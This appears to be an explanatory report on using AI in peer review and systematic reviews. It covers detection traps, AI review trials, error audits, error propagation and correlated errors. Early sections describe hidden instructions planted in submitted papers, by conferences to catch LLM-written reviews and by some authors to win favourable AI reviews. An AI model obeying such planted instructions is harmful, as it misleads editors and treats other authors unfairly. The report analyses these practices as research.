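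The evidence against these reviewers was strong. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a 0.0001 probability that the method would wrongly flag even one review written under the ban. But the method misses many offenders. In tests before the deadline, most LLMs followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, and reviewers could avoid detection by removing the marker or rewriting the answer. News of the markers was public for almost the whole review period, so the people ICML caught were probably among the most careless. The method also can't show whether a reviewer had read the paper, and Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgement about the quality of the flagged reviews.

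NeurIPS, whose handbook forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with unsanctioned LLMs, used a similar trap in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections from several reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, argued that the trap presumes reviewers are acting in bad faith. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called it a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that the method is feasible and that he had rarely seen such strong support for a measure, because people were tired of reviewers who paste in AI text without any effort.

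The complaint about trust is weaker against ICML than against NeurIPS. ICML did not apply the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy, so the people it caught had broken a promise they had been free not to make. Authors had also been told that no LLM would review their papers, and a conference that never checks such a promise is asking them for a good deal of trust too.

The traps can also hurt innocent authors. Some authors hide instructions of their own to win favourable AI reviews, so a reviewer who finds a hidden instruction may not know who put it there. Auer at first rejected a NeurIPS paper because it contained a hidden instruction, and withdrew his objection only after finding a similar one in a second paper. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the traps not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't help if a reviewer never mentions finding one.

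The two conferences' evidence may not be equally strong. The NeurIPS phrases quoted by The Transmitter include "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write, and Atito found the same instruction in all four of her papers. ICML's very low risk of a false accusation depends on using rare phrases drawn separately for each paper. NeurIPS won't discuss its method in detail, so outsiders can't calculate its risk.

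### AI feedback and AI reviews from the organisers

Organisers can also provide the AI themselves, which removes the need to police reviewers' use of it. ICLR tried this in 2025 with a program that commented on reviews before the papers' authors saw the reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback. The program used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in five steps to look for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

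Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The program sent no feedback on some selected reviews, mostly because it found nothing to improve. Even if none of those were revised, the revision rate across all selected reviews was 22%, so the feedback clearly had an effect. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The writers of these reviews had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average improvement was probably smaller. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly.

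Thakkar and colleagues designed the program to sharpen reviewers' own points without adding new ones, but the distinction is hard to maintain. One reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The program suggested asking how the method might be adapted to object detection and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted both questions into the review word for word. ICML's permissive policy would forbid a reviewer from asking a chatbot for those questions.

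In its 2026 round, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence had AI write whole reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper in five stages, using a code interpreter to check calculations and web search to look for related work, and then criticised and revised its own draft. Authors and reviewers could see that an AI had written the review. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviews.

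Authors, reviewers and chairs could then rate both kinds of review from −2 to 2 on nine criteria. AI reviews did better on six, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three, being more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38), contain technical errors themselves (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). AI reviews can be better at finding errors and still make more of their own because they raise more points.

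The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly than reviewers do, this would skew the overall averages in the AI's favour. Reviewers and chairs also preferred the AI reviews, but by a smaller margin. Of these more experienced readers, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

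EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is testing several AI review systems in 2026. According to Kim and colleagues, the conference shows the AI reviews only to authors, and only after they have replied to the human reviewers, so the AI reviews can't influence that exchange.

### Finding flaws that people miss

The strongest argument for AI reviewers is that human reviewers miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. If an AI system can find such flaws for a few dollars, refusing to use it lets avoidable mistakes into the literature.

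The best support for AI assistance in peer review comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. All three AI reviewers scored higher than the lowest-rated human reviewer on correctness, significance and evidence. Of the issues in the study, 26% came only from AI reviewers. The study still recommends using AI to complement human reviewers, not replace them. AI reviewers also overlapped with each other more than human reviewers did, so a second AI reviewer may add fewer new criticisms than a second human would.

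Other researchers plant errors in papers and count how many an AI reviewer finds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and small numerical slips to abstracts that contradicted the paper. They tested each model both with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with detailed instructions. They also tested their own system, Skepthical, which uses several models, runs code to check numbers and reads the cited papers.

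| AI reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot with a short request may get far less than the technology can offer. In astrophysics, misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to find. Skepthical found 47% of them, and no other system found more than 27%, probably because only Skepthical was required to open the cited papers.

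Zubeldia and colleagues also measured false alarms, which many such tests leave out. They ran every system on copies of the papers without planted errors and calculated the share of its criticisms that were clearly false. The share for Skepthical was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, or about seven false criticisms across 30 papers. For single models with detailed instructions, it ranged from 3.4% to 22.7%. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an editor who rejected machine learning papers because of them would usually be wrong.

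LLMs did most of the marking in this test, and a human check covered only one paper. Skepthical's own mathematics module also determined whether mathematical criticisms were false, which may have favoured Skepthical. The figures leave out criticisms that the markers found ambiguous, though an author would still have to answer those.

Detection rates were similar for errors planted in psychology papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into 10 papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, the commercial tool Reviewer3 found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that some might be unreported. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to find its 71 errors. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments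 were correct, so it is unknown how much time a reader would waste on them.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones researchers make themselves. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used real errors in proofs and equations from mathematics and computer science papers. The tool (PAT) found 89.7% of them, while the model it runs on, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found just over half when used alone. Someone had already discovered these errors, and a reader can verify errors of this type line by line.

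None of these three tests had human reviewers check the same papers, so they don't show how many of the errors people would have missed. But the results, together with the 45 scientists' ratings, are a good reason to have AI look for errors in every paper. Stronger models have also come out since.

The case for letting AI decide which papers to accept is much weaker. The most frequent complaint in written comments on the AAAI reviews was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference, and their system found 76% of those affecting correctness but only 45% of those affecting significance. In Baumann and colleagues' test on 60 ICLR papers, two AI reviewers gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. The correlation between the AI and human scores was only 0.15. Human reviewers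 also disagree considerably with each other, so this doesn't prove that the AI scores were wrong. But a conference that used them with its usual threshold would accept far more papers.

Authors can use a list of possible errors before reviewers judge the paper. ICML offered PAT to authors in January 2026, before the submission deadline, and it generated comments on about 4,500 papers. Reviewers and chairs never saw the comments. An author who knows the proof can often dismiss a false alarm in minutes, while the same false alarm in a review might get the paper rejected.

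## How errors carry through to conclusions

An AI evaluator's error in a systematic review or a funding round may go unnoticed until later steps have built on it. Error propagation is the effect of a mistake at one step on everything that depends on it. Eligible studies can drop out at one step after another until too few remain. A missing study or a wrong number can shift a combined estimate. Errors in a finished review can also reach users such as a guideline panel or the developer of another AI evaluator.

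### Losses along a chain

Suppose that 100 eligible studies exist, and that the search, the screening of abstracts and the screening of full texts each keep 95% of those that reach them. Software then extracts the result correctly from 93% of the remaining studies, which is roughly otto-SR's accuracy. The share of studies that reach the analysis with the right result is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80

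About 14 studies never reach the analysis and another 6 enter it with a wrong result, although no single step looks bad.

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, do a similar calculation for their own system, which takes a review through ten steps. At 95% accuracy per step, overall accuracy would fall to 60% by the end. They consider this figure far too pessimistic, because people correct some errors at fixed checkpoints and ordinary statistical software does the review's calculations. They also point out that many errors don't compound. For example, a wrongly excluded study is absent from the later steps. But its absence can still change the review's result.

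Multiplying the rates assumes that a study's chances at one step are independent of its chances at the next. If the same five studies are hard at every selection step, those steps lose 5 studies instead of 14, and about 88 reach the analysis with the right result. Fewer studies are lost, but those that are lost are probably all of one kind. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* found that LLMs were more likely to exclude studies when the inclusion criteria were complex, because they applied the criteria more strictly than people do at the abstract stage. Looser prompts raised sensitivity to 98%, though the margin of error extended down to 74%.

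Real chains can lose far more than 5% per step. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 86 published meta-analyses. One system built on GPT-5.4 found 79.3% of the articles that the original reviewers included. It kept only 49.0% of these after screening titles and abstracts, so its final lists contained 39.3% of the total. A better search would not necessarily have helped. In a simpler set-up, GPT-5.4 received only the articles that belonged in each review, and its reports still listed just 48% of them. It had to write each report in a single response, which probably encouraged it to list too few.

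Some studies are lost through failures in search or retrieval rather than errors of judgement. The system in *AutoSynthesis* (2026) recovered five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it could not download the full text of the other. Tests that start with a fixed set of documents do not measure these losses.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

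An AI system can extract a real number from a trial that is the wrong one for the review. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on seven reviews, with each system working from its own earlier outputs, and traced some of the errors. One review, of thrombectomy (removing a blood clot through a catheter) after large strokes, asked how many patients died within 90 days. For one trial, a system called OpenHands reported deaths in hospital instead.

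| | Deaths with thrombectomy | Deaths with medical treatment alone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital (reported as 90-day deaths) | 42 of 178 (24%) | 44 of 174 (25%) | 0.93 |
| Within 90 days (correct) | 68 of 177 (38%) | 71 of 171 (42%) | 0.93 |

The mistake barely changes the risk ratio, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. But a reader would think that about a quarter of these patients die within 90 days, when the true figure is about 40%. A checker who searched the trial report for the numbers would find them, but under a different heading.

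For another trial in the same review, meta-pipe reported that 58 treated patients had died or needed constant care, when the correct number was 36. If the group sizes were right, this error inflated the trial's risk ratio by about 60%, and the wrong number went into the statistics and the manuscript. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Models often found the right values but mixed up which analyses they came from, especially in papers that used the same variables in several tables, and the errors grew in statistics calculated from those values.

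Omissions can be easier to notice. For one outcome, a third system gave results for only one of six studies, so it could not combine results across studies or fully rate the certainty of the evidence. *SciLitBench* (2026) warns of a less visible omission, in which a convincing summary leaves out much of the relevant evidence.

Using ordinary software for a calculation prevents errors only if an LLM can't change the result afterwards. In a version of MetaRigor without some of its safeguards, the model used a calculator eight times while rating the certainty of evidence. All eight answers were correct, but the model replaced four of them with wrong ones in its final output. In one case, it rated imprecision as not serious because the confidence interval excluded "no effect", and ignored whether the trials had enough patients. Eight uses are too few to estimate how often this happens.

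### One missing trial

A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise studies, so the effect of losing a study depends on its precision as well as its result. Statisticians usually combine the logarithms of the risk ratios. The logarithm is 0 if the treatment makes no difference and negative if it lowers the risk.

Suppose three trials test a drug for preventing heart attacks. Trial A has a log risk ratio of −0.30 with a standard error of 0.15, trial B has −0.25 with a standard error of 0.20, and trial C has +0.05 with a standard error of 0.15. In the simplest method, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which gives 44.4 for A and C and 25 for B. The combined estimate is

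(44.4 × −0.30 + 25 × −0.25 + 44.4 × 0.05) / (44.4 + 25 + 44.4) ≈ −0.15

Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or about 0.094, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The table shows what happens if screening misses one of the trials.

| Trials combined | Log risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −0.15 | −0.34 to 0.03 |
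| B and C | −0.06 | −0.29 to 0.18 |
| A and C | −0.13 | −0.33 to 0.08 |
| A and B | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |

With all three trials, the drug may cut the risk of a heart attack by as much as 29% or raise it by as much as 3%, so the result is inconclusive. If screening misses trial C, the drug appears to cut the risk by 25%, with an interval from 5% to 40%, so the result appears to show a benefit.

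If the evaluator misses one of the three trials at random, it has a one in three chance of missing C. Missing A or B leaves the result inconclusive. The average of the three two-trial estimates is almost the same as the estimate from all three trials, so random misses make reviews less precise without favouring the drug on average. But an evaluator that tends to miss trials like C will consistently make treatments look better than they are.

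An AI evaluator could have this tendency without any preference for positive results. Abstracts sometimes leave out disappointing outcomes, as the breast cancer abstract did with time to treatment failure. If a review asked about that outcome, an evaluator that read only abstracts might reject the trial as irrelevant but keep one whose abstract reported a striking result on the same outcome. How often this happens in AI screening is unknown.

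### How often missed studies change a conclusion

Most missed studies don't reverse a conclusion. In *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, Kusa, Knoth and colleagues (2023) randomly removed publications from 32 Cochrane reviews with a total of 824 outcomes. Removing one publication per review changed 4.6% of the outcomes, even though 97% of the studies remained. Removing five changed 24%, but these figures include any numerical change, however small. With five publications removed, about 80 outcomes had no data left, and only about 8 of the others switched direction.

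Losing more studies has similar effects. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) recalculated 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses as if the reviewers had searched only PubMed, a free database of medical papers. This kept 89% of the studies, about the same share as one person screening alone. In 19% of the meta-analyses, the estimate shifted by at least 5% or no data remained. Statistical significance changed in 6.5%, and the errors did not consistently favour treatment. The paper cites a survey in which guideline developers and policymakers would accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer, so some might accept this shortcut.

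The typical meta-analysis in that study included only four studies. If three selection steps each keep 95% of studies independently, the chance that all four pass all three steps is 54%.

Whether a changed number changes the conclusion is partly a matter of judgement. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020) produced nine quick reviews on three topics and showed the results to the teams that had written the full Cochrane reviews. The Cochrane teams would have kept their conclusion in seven cases. Three of those seven quick reviews, on prostate cancer, had found only 40% to 60% of the studies, and the team said it would have been less certain. In the other two cases, on cash payments to people in poorer countries, the team could no longer draw a conclusion. The Cochrane teams already knew the full evidence, which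 may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

In larger samples, too, conclusions seem to lose certainty more often than they reverse. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues repeated the searches for 60 Cochrane reviews with various shortcuts and asked the reviews' authors about their conclusions. According to Marshall and colleagues, conclusions were likely to change in 8% to 27% of cases, depending on the shortcut. Kusa and colleagues report that conclusions reversed in only 2% of cases when the search combined two sources.

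*Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (Norman, Leeflang and colleagues, 2019) makes the best argument against insisting on near-perfect sensitivity. The researchers simulated screening for 48 reviews, with software ranking the records and prompting the screeners to stop once they had enough studies. On average this found 70% of the relevant studies, but the estimates of test accuracy were off by only 1.3%. Norman and colleagues argue that an incomplete set of studies can be as unbiased as a complete one if it is essentially a random sample.

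That condition is doubtful for LLMs, which can misread a criterion and reject every study of a certain type. None of these five studies examined misses by LLMs, so their reassuring results may not apply to LLM screening. *MetaSyn* does include such misses, and the systems it tested matched the overall direction of the published conclusion in only 51% to 62% of cases. Systems that found more of the studies did not clearly do better, so missing studies were probably not the only problem.

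### Does a human check catch the errors?

The usual safeguard is to have a person check the AI system's work. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should review screening decisions before they affect the synthesis. Flemyng and colleagues require human oversight and ask review authors to consider how much risk of a wrong conclusion their readers can tolerate.

How much human checking helps depends on what the person checks. In the example with 100 eligible studies, a person who corrected half of the extraction errors would raise the number of correctly recorded studies from 80 to only 83, because most of the losses happened before extraction. A person who reread all the excluded abstracts and full texts and rescued 87% of the wrongly excluded studies would raise the number to 87, but would have to read everything, which is the work the AI system was supposed to save.

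Human checkers can also introduce errors. Suppose software extracts 930 of 1,000 values correctly and a person corrects 40% of the 70 errors, roughly the share that experts corrected in the forest plot test. If the person also spoils 3% of the correct values, the check fixes 28 errors and adds about 28 new ones, leaving the total at about 70. The more accurate the software, the fewer correct values a checker can spoil before the check adds more errors than it removes. Lin and Yeh require five human decisions in their system but leave open whether these improve its accuracy.

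Experience doesn't necessarily make someone a better checker. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* (Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues, 2023) studied 33 cases in which one person screened a set of records alone. After adjustment for the number of screeners, the most experienced group wrongly excluded 2.2 times as many studies as the group with average experience. The researchers did not investigate why.

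People reject some of what an AI system suggests, but not reliably. The "la Caixa" Foundation's readers often overruled its models, for example, while an ICLR reviewer pasted in AI-suggested questions unchanged. These cases can't show what the same people would have decided without AI.

The order in which people and AI do the work may matter. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) had Claude extract the data and a person verify it. This can save work, but the person sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose that one person and one AI tool each extract the data, and that a second person settle the differences. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) used LLMs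 as a second opinion after people had screened the records, and the LLMs flagged studies that the people had wrongly excluded.

If a person makes a judgement before seeing the AI answer, the answer cannot influence that judgement. This is a good reason for people to judge first when decisions are important, but none of these three studies compared different orders on the same material.

Teams can save time by having people check only the doubtful cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* used two LLMs for screening and sent low-confidence decisions to a person. The review team acknowledges that both models could confidently reject a relevant study, which no person would then automatically see. The team also checked a random sample of records, which helps estimate how common such errors are but recovers few of the wrongly rejected studies.

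### When an error becomes someone else's evidence

People act on reviews without repeating the work. Affengruber and colleagues cite a study in which Australian policy agencies used 134 of the 150 rapid reviews they had commissioned, for example to decide the details of a programme. If a guideline panel relied on a review that had lost trial C, it might recommend the drug, and a doctor reading the guideline would have no reason to suspect a trial was missing. Updating the review may not help, because an update often keeps the old list of studies and searches only for newer ones.

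Invented references can spread in a similar way, because a busy peer reviewer may not look up every reference. AI reviewers can also miss problems with references, as they did in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. Once a paper with an invented reference is published, other authors may copy the reference, and each copy makes it look more genuine.

An invented study is less likely to enter a meta-analysis than invented data attributed to a real study, because reviewers start from database records and need the full text. Helms Andersen and colleagues found seven invented values, about 4% of the data that two AI tools had extracted. Someone who reuses a review's data table would have to go back to the original papers to find such values.

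AI systems can also count the same evidence twice. In *MetaSyn*, the search software ranked highly 1,135 articles that the published reviews had not selected. Of these, 167 were themselves reviews or similar syntheses. An AI evaluator that mistook one of them for a new study could add the same patients to the analysis again, making the result look more certain than it is.

Errors can pass into later AI evaluators through their training data. Pangram labelled 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews AI-generated, so a developer who used all the reviews as examples of human judgement would partly be training the new evaluator on AI judgement. If AI also chose the scores in those 21%, and scored papers 1.8 points higher than people would, as the more severe AI reviewer did in Baumann and colleagues' test, the average score would be almost 0.4 points too high. The real effect may be smaller, because many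 reviewers who use AI to write the text probably still choose the score themselves.

Published reviews also serve as answer keys for testing AI evaluators. If a review contains an AI error, a later evaluator that makes the same error will be marked correct.

Researchers can recover some missed studies from other sources. In Waffenschmidt and colleagues' study, people screening alone missed 29 studies, but 24 of them appeared in reference lists or trial registries, and the other five would not have changed any conclusion. Reference lists help because other researchers, working separately, have usually made different mistakes. If those researchers relied on the same AI evaluator, their lists could lack the same studies.

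## When many evaluators share the same errors

A researcher whose proposal fails can try another funder, and an author can send a rejected paper to another journal. These second chances work because different people usually make different mistakes. They work less well if everyone relies on the same AI evaluator, or on several that make the same mistakes.

Homogenised judgement means that evaluators who are supposed to judge separately reach the same judgements, including the wrong ones. Consistency means only that one evaluator gives the same answer when it judges the same item again. The harm comes from correlated error, a tendency of several evaluators to be wrong about the same items in the same direction. Agreement can be harmless, since two evaluators may agree because both are right. Evaluators can share a bias, which is error in a fixed direction, such as scoring all theoretical work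 too low. They can also share errors that have no fixed direction across items, for example by all overrating one proposal and underrating another.

### One proposal and five funders

Suppose a researcher sends a sound proposal to five funders, each with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five follow the same AI evaluator, they make the same decision, so the chance is 30%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is roughly 11% to 15%, depending on the statistical model. No funder could detect the difference by checking only its own decisions, because each funder wrongly rejects 30% of sound proposals in all three cases.

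Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring. They had 20 LLMs rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used one of the LLMs, picked at random, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same LLM for the same job, 75% would get none. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable, so not all of them were rejected by mistake.

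Being rejected everywhere is bad for the applicant, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of projects that go ahead, because a funder with a fixed budget spends the money on another proposal. In a second simulation, each employer filled one post. Hired applicants got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same LLM, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The harm to research depends on whether the replacement projects are worse than the rejected ones.

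### A better tool can lead to worse decisions

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than each evaluator it replaces.

Their model has two employers, but it works equally well for two funders that each pay for one project. Each funder ranks the proposals with its own panel or uses an AI ranking available to both. The funders then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked proposal still available. The table applies one version of the model to three proposals worth 10, 5 and 0 points. Each panel puts the best proposal first 57% of the time, and the AI does so 60%.

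| | Funder 1 gets, on average | Funder 2 gets, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own panels | 6.21 | 6.21 | 12.42 |
| Only funder 1 uses the AI | 6.38 | 6.14 | 12.53 |
| Both use the AI | 6.18 | 6.18 | 12.36 |

Each funder does better with the AI, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each does worse than if neither did, because the funder that chooses second has to take the proposal the AI ranked second. With its own panel, it would often get that panel's first choice, which might be a good proposal that the AI ranked too low. The two funders' combined total is highest when only one uses the AI.

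The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the AI puts the best proposal first at least 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%. Their proof also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, sharing a ranking is better than using independent ones of the same accuracy. The argument is therefore strongest against a tool that is slightly better than people, and weak against one that is much better.

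In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that the loss is at most half of the best achievable total value, however many employers and sources of advice there are. They call this reassuring, but a research funder might find a guarantee of half too weak. The limit also requires that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If an AI evaluator regularly ranks a certain kind of good research below weaker work, this condition fails and the loss can be larger.

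### How many judges a panel is worth

In peer review, several evaluators usually judge the same paper and someone combines their judgements. Averaging cancels part of their individual errors but none of the errors they all share. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that would be as reliable as the panel:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula assumes that the judges' errors are equally large. Four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.49 count as 4 / 2.47, or about 1.6, independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/r, which is about 2 in this case.

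In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine LLMs from seven model families. The LLMs judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the LLMs' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine LLMs agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, so a unanimous verdict from several AI evaluators is weaker evidence than it looks.

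Kohli estimates that human panels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks. This comparison probably makes people look better than they are, because the majority view was treated as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people made counted as correct.

The r in the formula has to be the correlation between judges' errors, not their scores, because two perfect judges would give identical scores without sharing any errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does the calculation separately for items whose true answer is "correct" and those whose true answer is "incorrect". Without that separation, two of its models looked much more prone to repeating their own errors than the rest. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 LLM judges and concludes that such a panel can't be worth more than 1.4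 to 2 independent judges. The paper seems to use the correlation of scores, so the true limit may be higher.

### AI reviews at ICLR 2026

The best evidence from peer review comes from Baumann and colleagues, who compared all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews and new AI reviews of 60 of the papers. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where identical reviews would score 1.

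| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, new AI reviews | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Different papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Different papers, actual ICLR reviews | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Two reviews of the same paper may be similar because both reviewers found the same real flaw. That is a less likely explanation for similarity between reviews of different papers, which usually have different flaws. But the gap in the actual ICLR reviews is small, and it shrinks by about half when the comparison includes only reviews of similar length. The much larger gap in the new AI reviews is probably partly due to the set-up, because both models got the same prompt and had to use the same format. One stock phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of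 the papers. In a sample of AI-labelled reviews from the conference, no such phrase appeared in even 1%.

The measure also doesn't show whether two similar reviews make the same argument. The scores are more useful for this. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the two models' scores, much higher than the 0.15 between AI and human scores. The correlation between two human reviewers was similarly low, at 0.14 for the same papers and 0.18 for the whole conference, so an AI score matched a human reviewer's score about as well as another person's did.

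By a rough calculation, about 0.33 of the 0.49 correlation between the models could be shared error. If human reviewers agree only because they perceive the same merit, that merit accounts for about 0.15² / 0.14, or 0.16, of the correlation between the models. The other 0.33 comes from something the models share with each other but not with people, which may be error or real merit that people miss. If it is all error, the models' errors correlate at 0.33 / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.39, and four such AI reviewers count as about 1.8 independent ones. With only 60 papers, the true correlation between the models could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.66.

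Baumann and colleagues also tested how well average review scores predicted which papers ICLR accepted. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. On 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-labelled review, AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores. They present the weaker prediction from AI scores as a practical downside of algorithmic monoculture.

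But acceptance is not an independent measure of merit, because the area chairs who made the decisions had read the reviews. The scores therefore influenced the decisions they were supposed to predict. If chairs gave less weight to reviews that looked AI-written, AI scores would predict acceptance badly even if they were accurate. Human scores also had an advantage on many papers because they averaged more reviews. On papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed, with human scores at 0.798 and AI scores at 0.751. The test is therefore weak evidence that AI scores measure merit less well than human scores.

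### Whether different models make different mistakes

Different LLMs make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 LLMs on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

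*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Without the correction, two accurate models would look alike because both are usually right.

They also had nine LLMs mark other models' answers without an answer key. The LLMs gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. An AI evaluator might therefore overlook an error in a paper written with a similar model, because both models tend to make that error.

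These results don't prove that LLMs share errors more than people do. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and neither study had people answer the same questions. The most accurate models may also seem to share errors when the answer key is wrong. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for the strongest models of late 2026.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 898 conference papers by 12 LLMs with reviews by humans. Nearly all of the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than the human reviewers did, by up to 20 percentage points, and several devoted a larger share to reproducibility. A conference that replaced people with any of these models would probably publish more badly explained papers. But the models differed widely in how generously they rated papers. On ICLR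 2025 papers, Llama 3.3 70B gave ratings 1.8 points above the human average on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 was 0.5 points below it.

### Unconventional work

Shared errors matter most for work that divides opinion, because such work may need only one supporter. Suppose an unusual but good proposal has an 80% chance of rejection at each of five funders. Its chance of winning at least one grant is 67% if the funders judge independently, but 20% if they all use the same evaluator.

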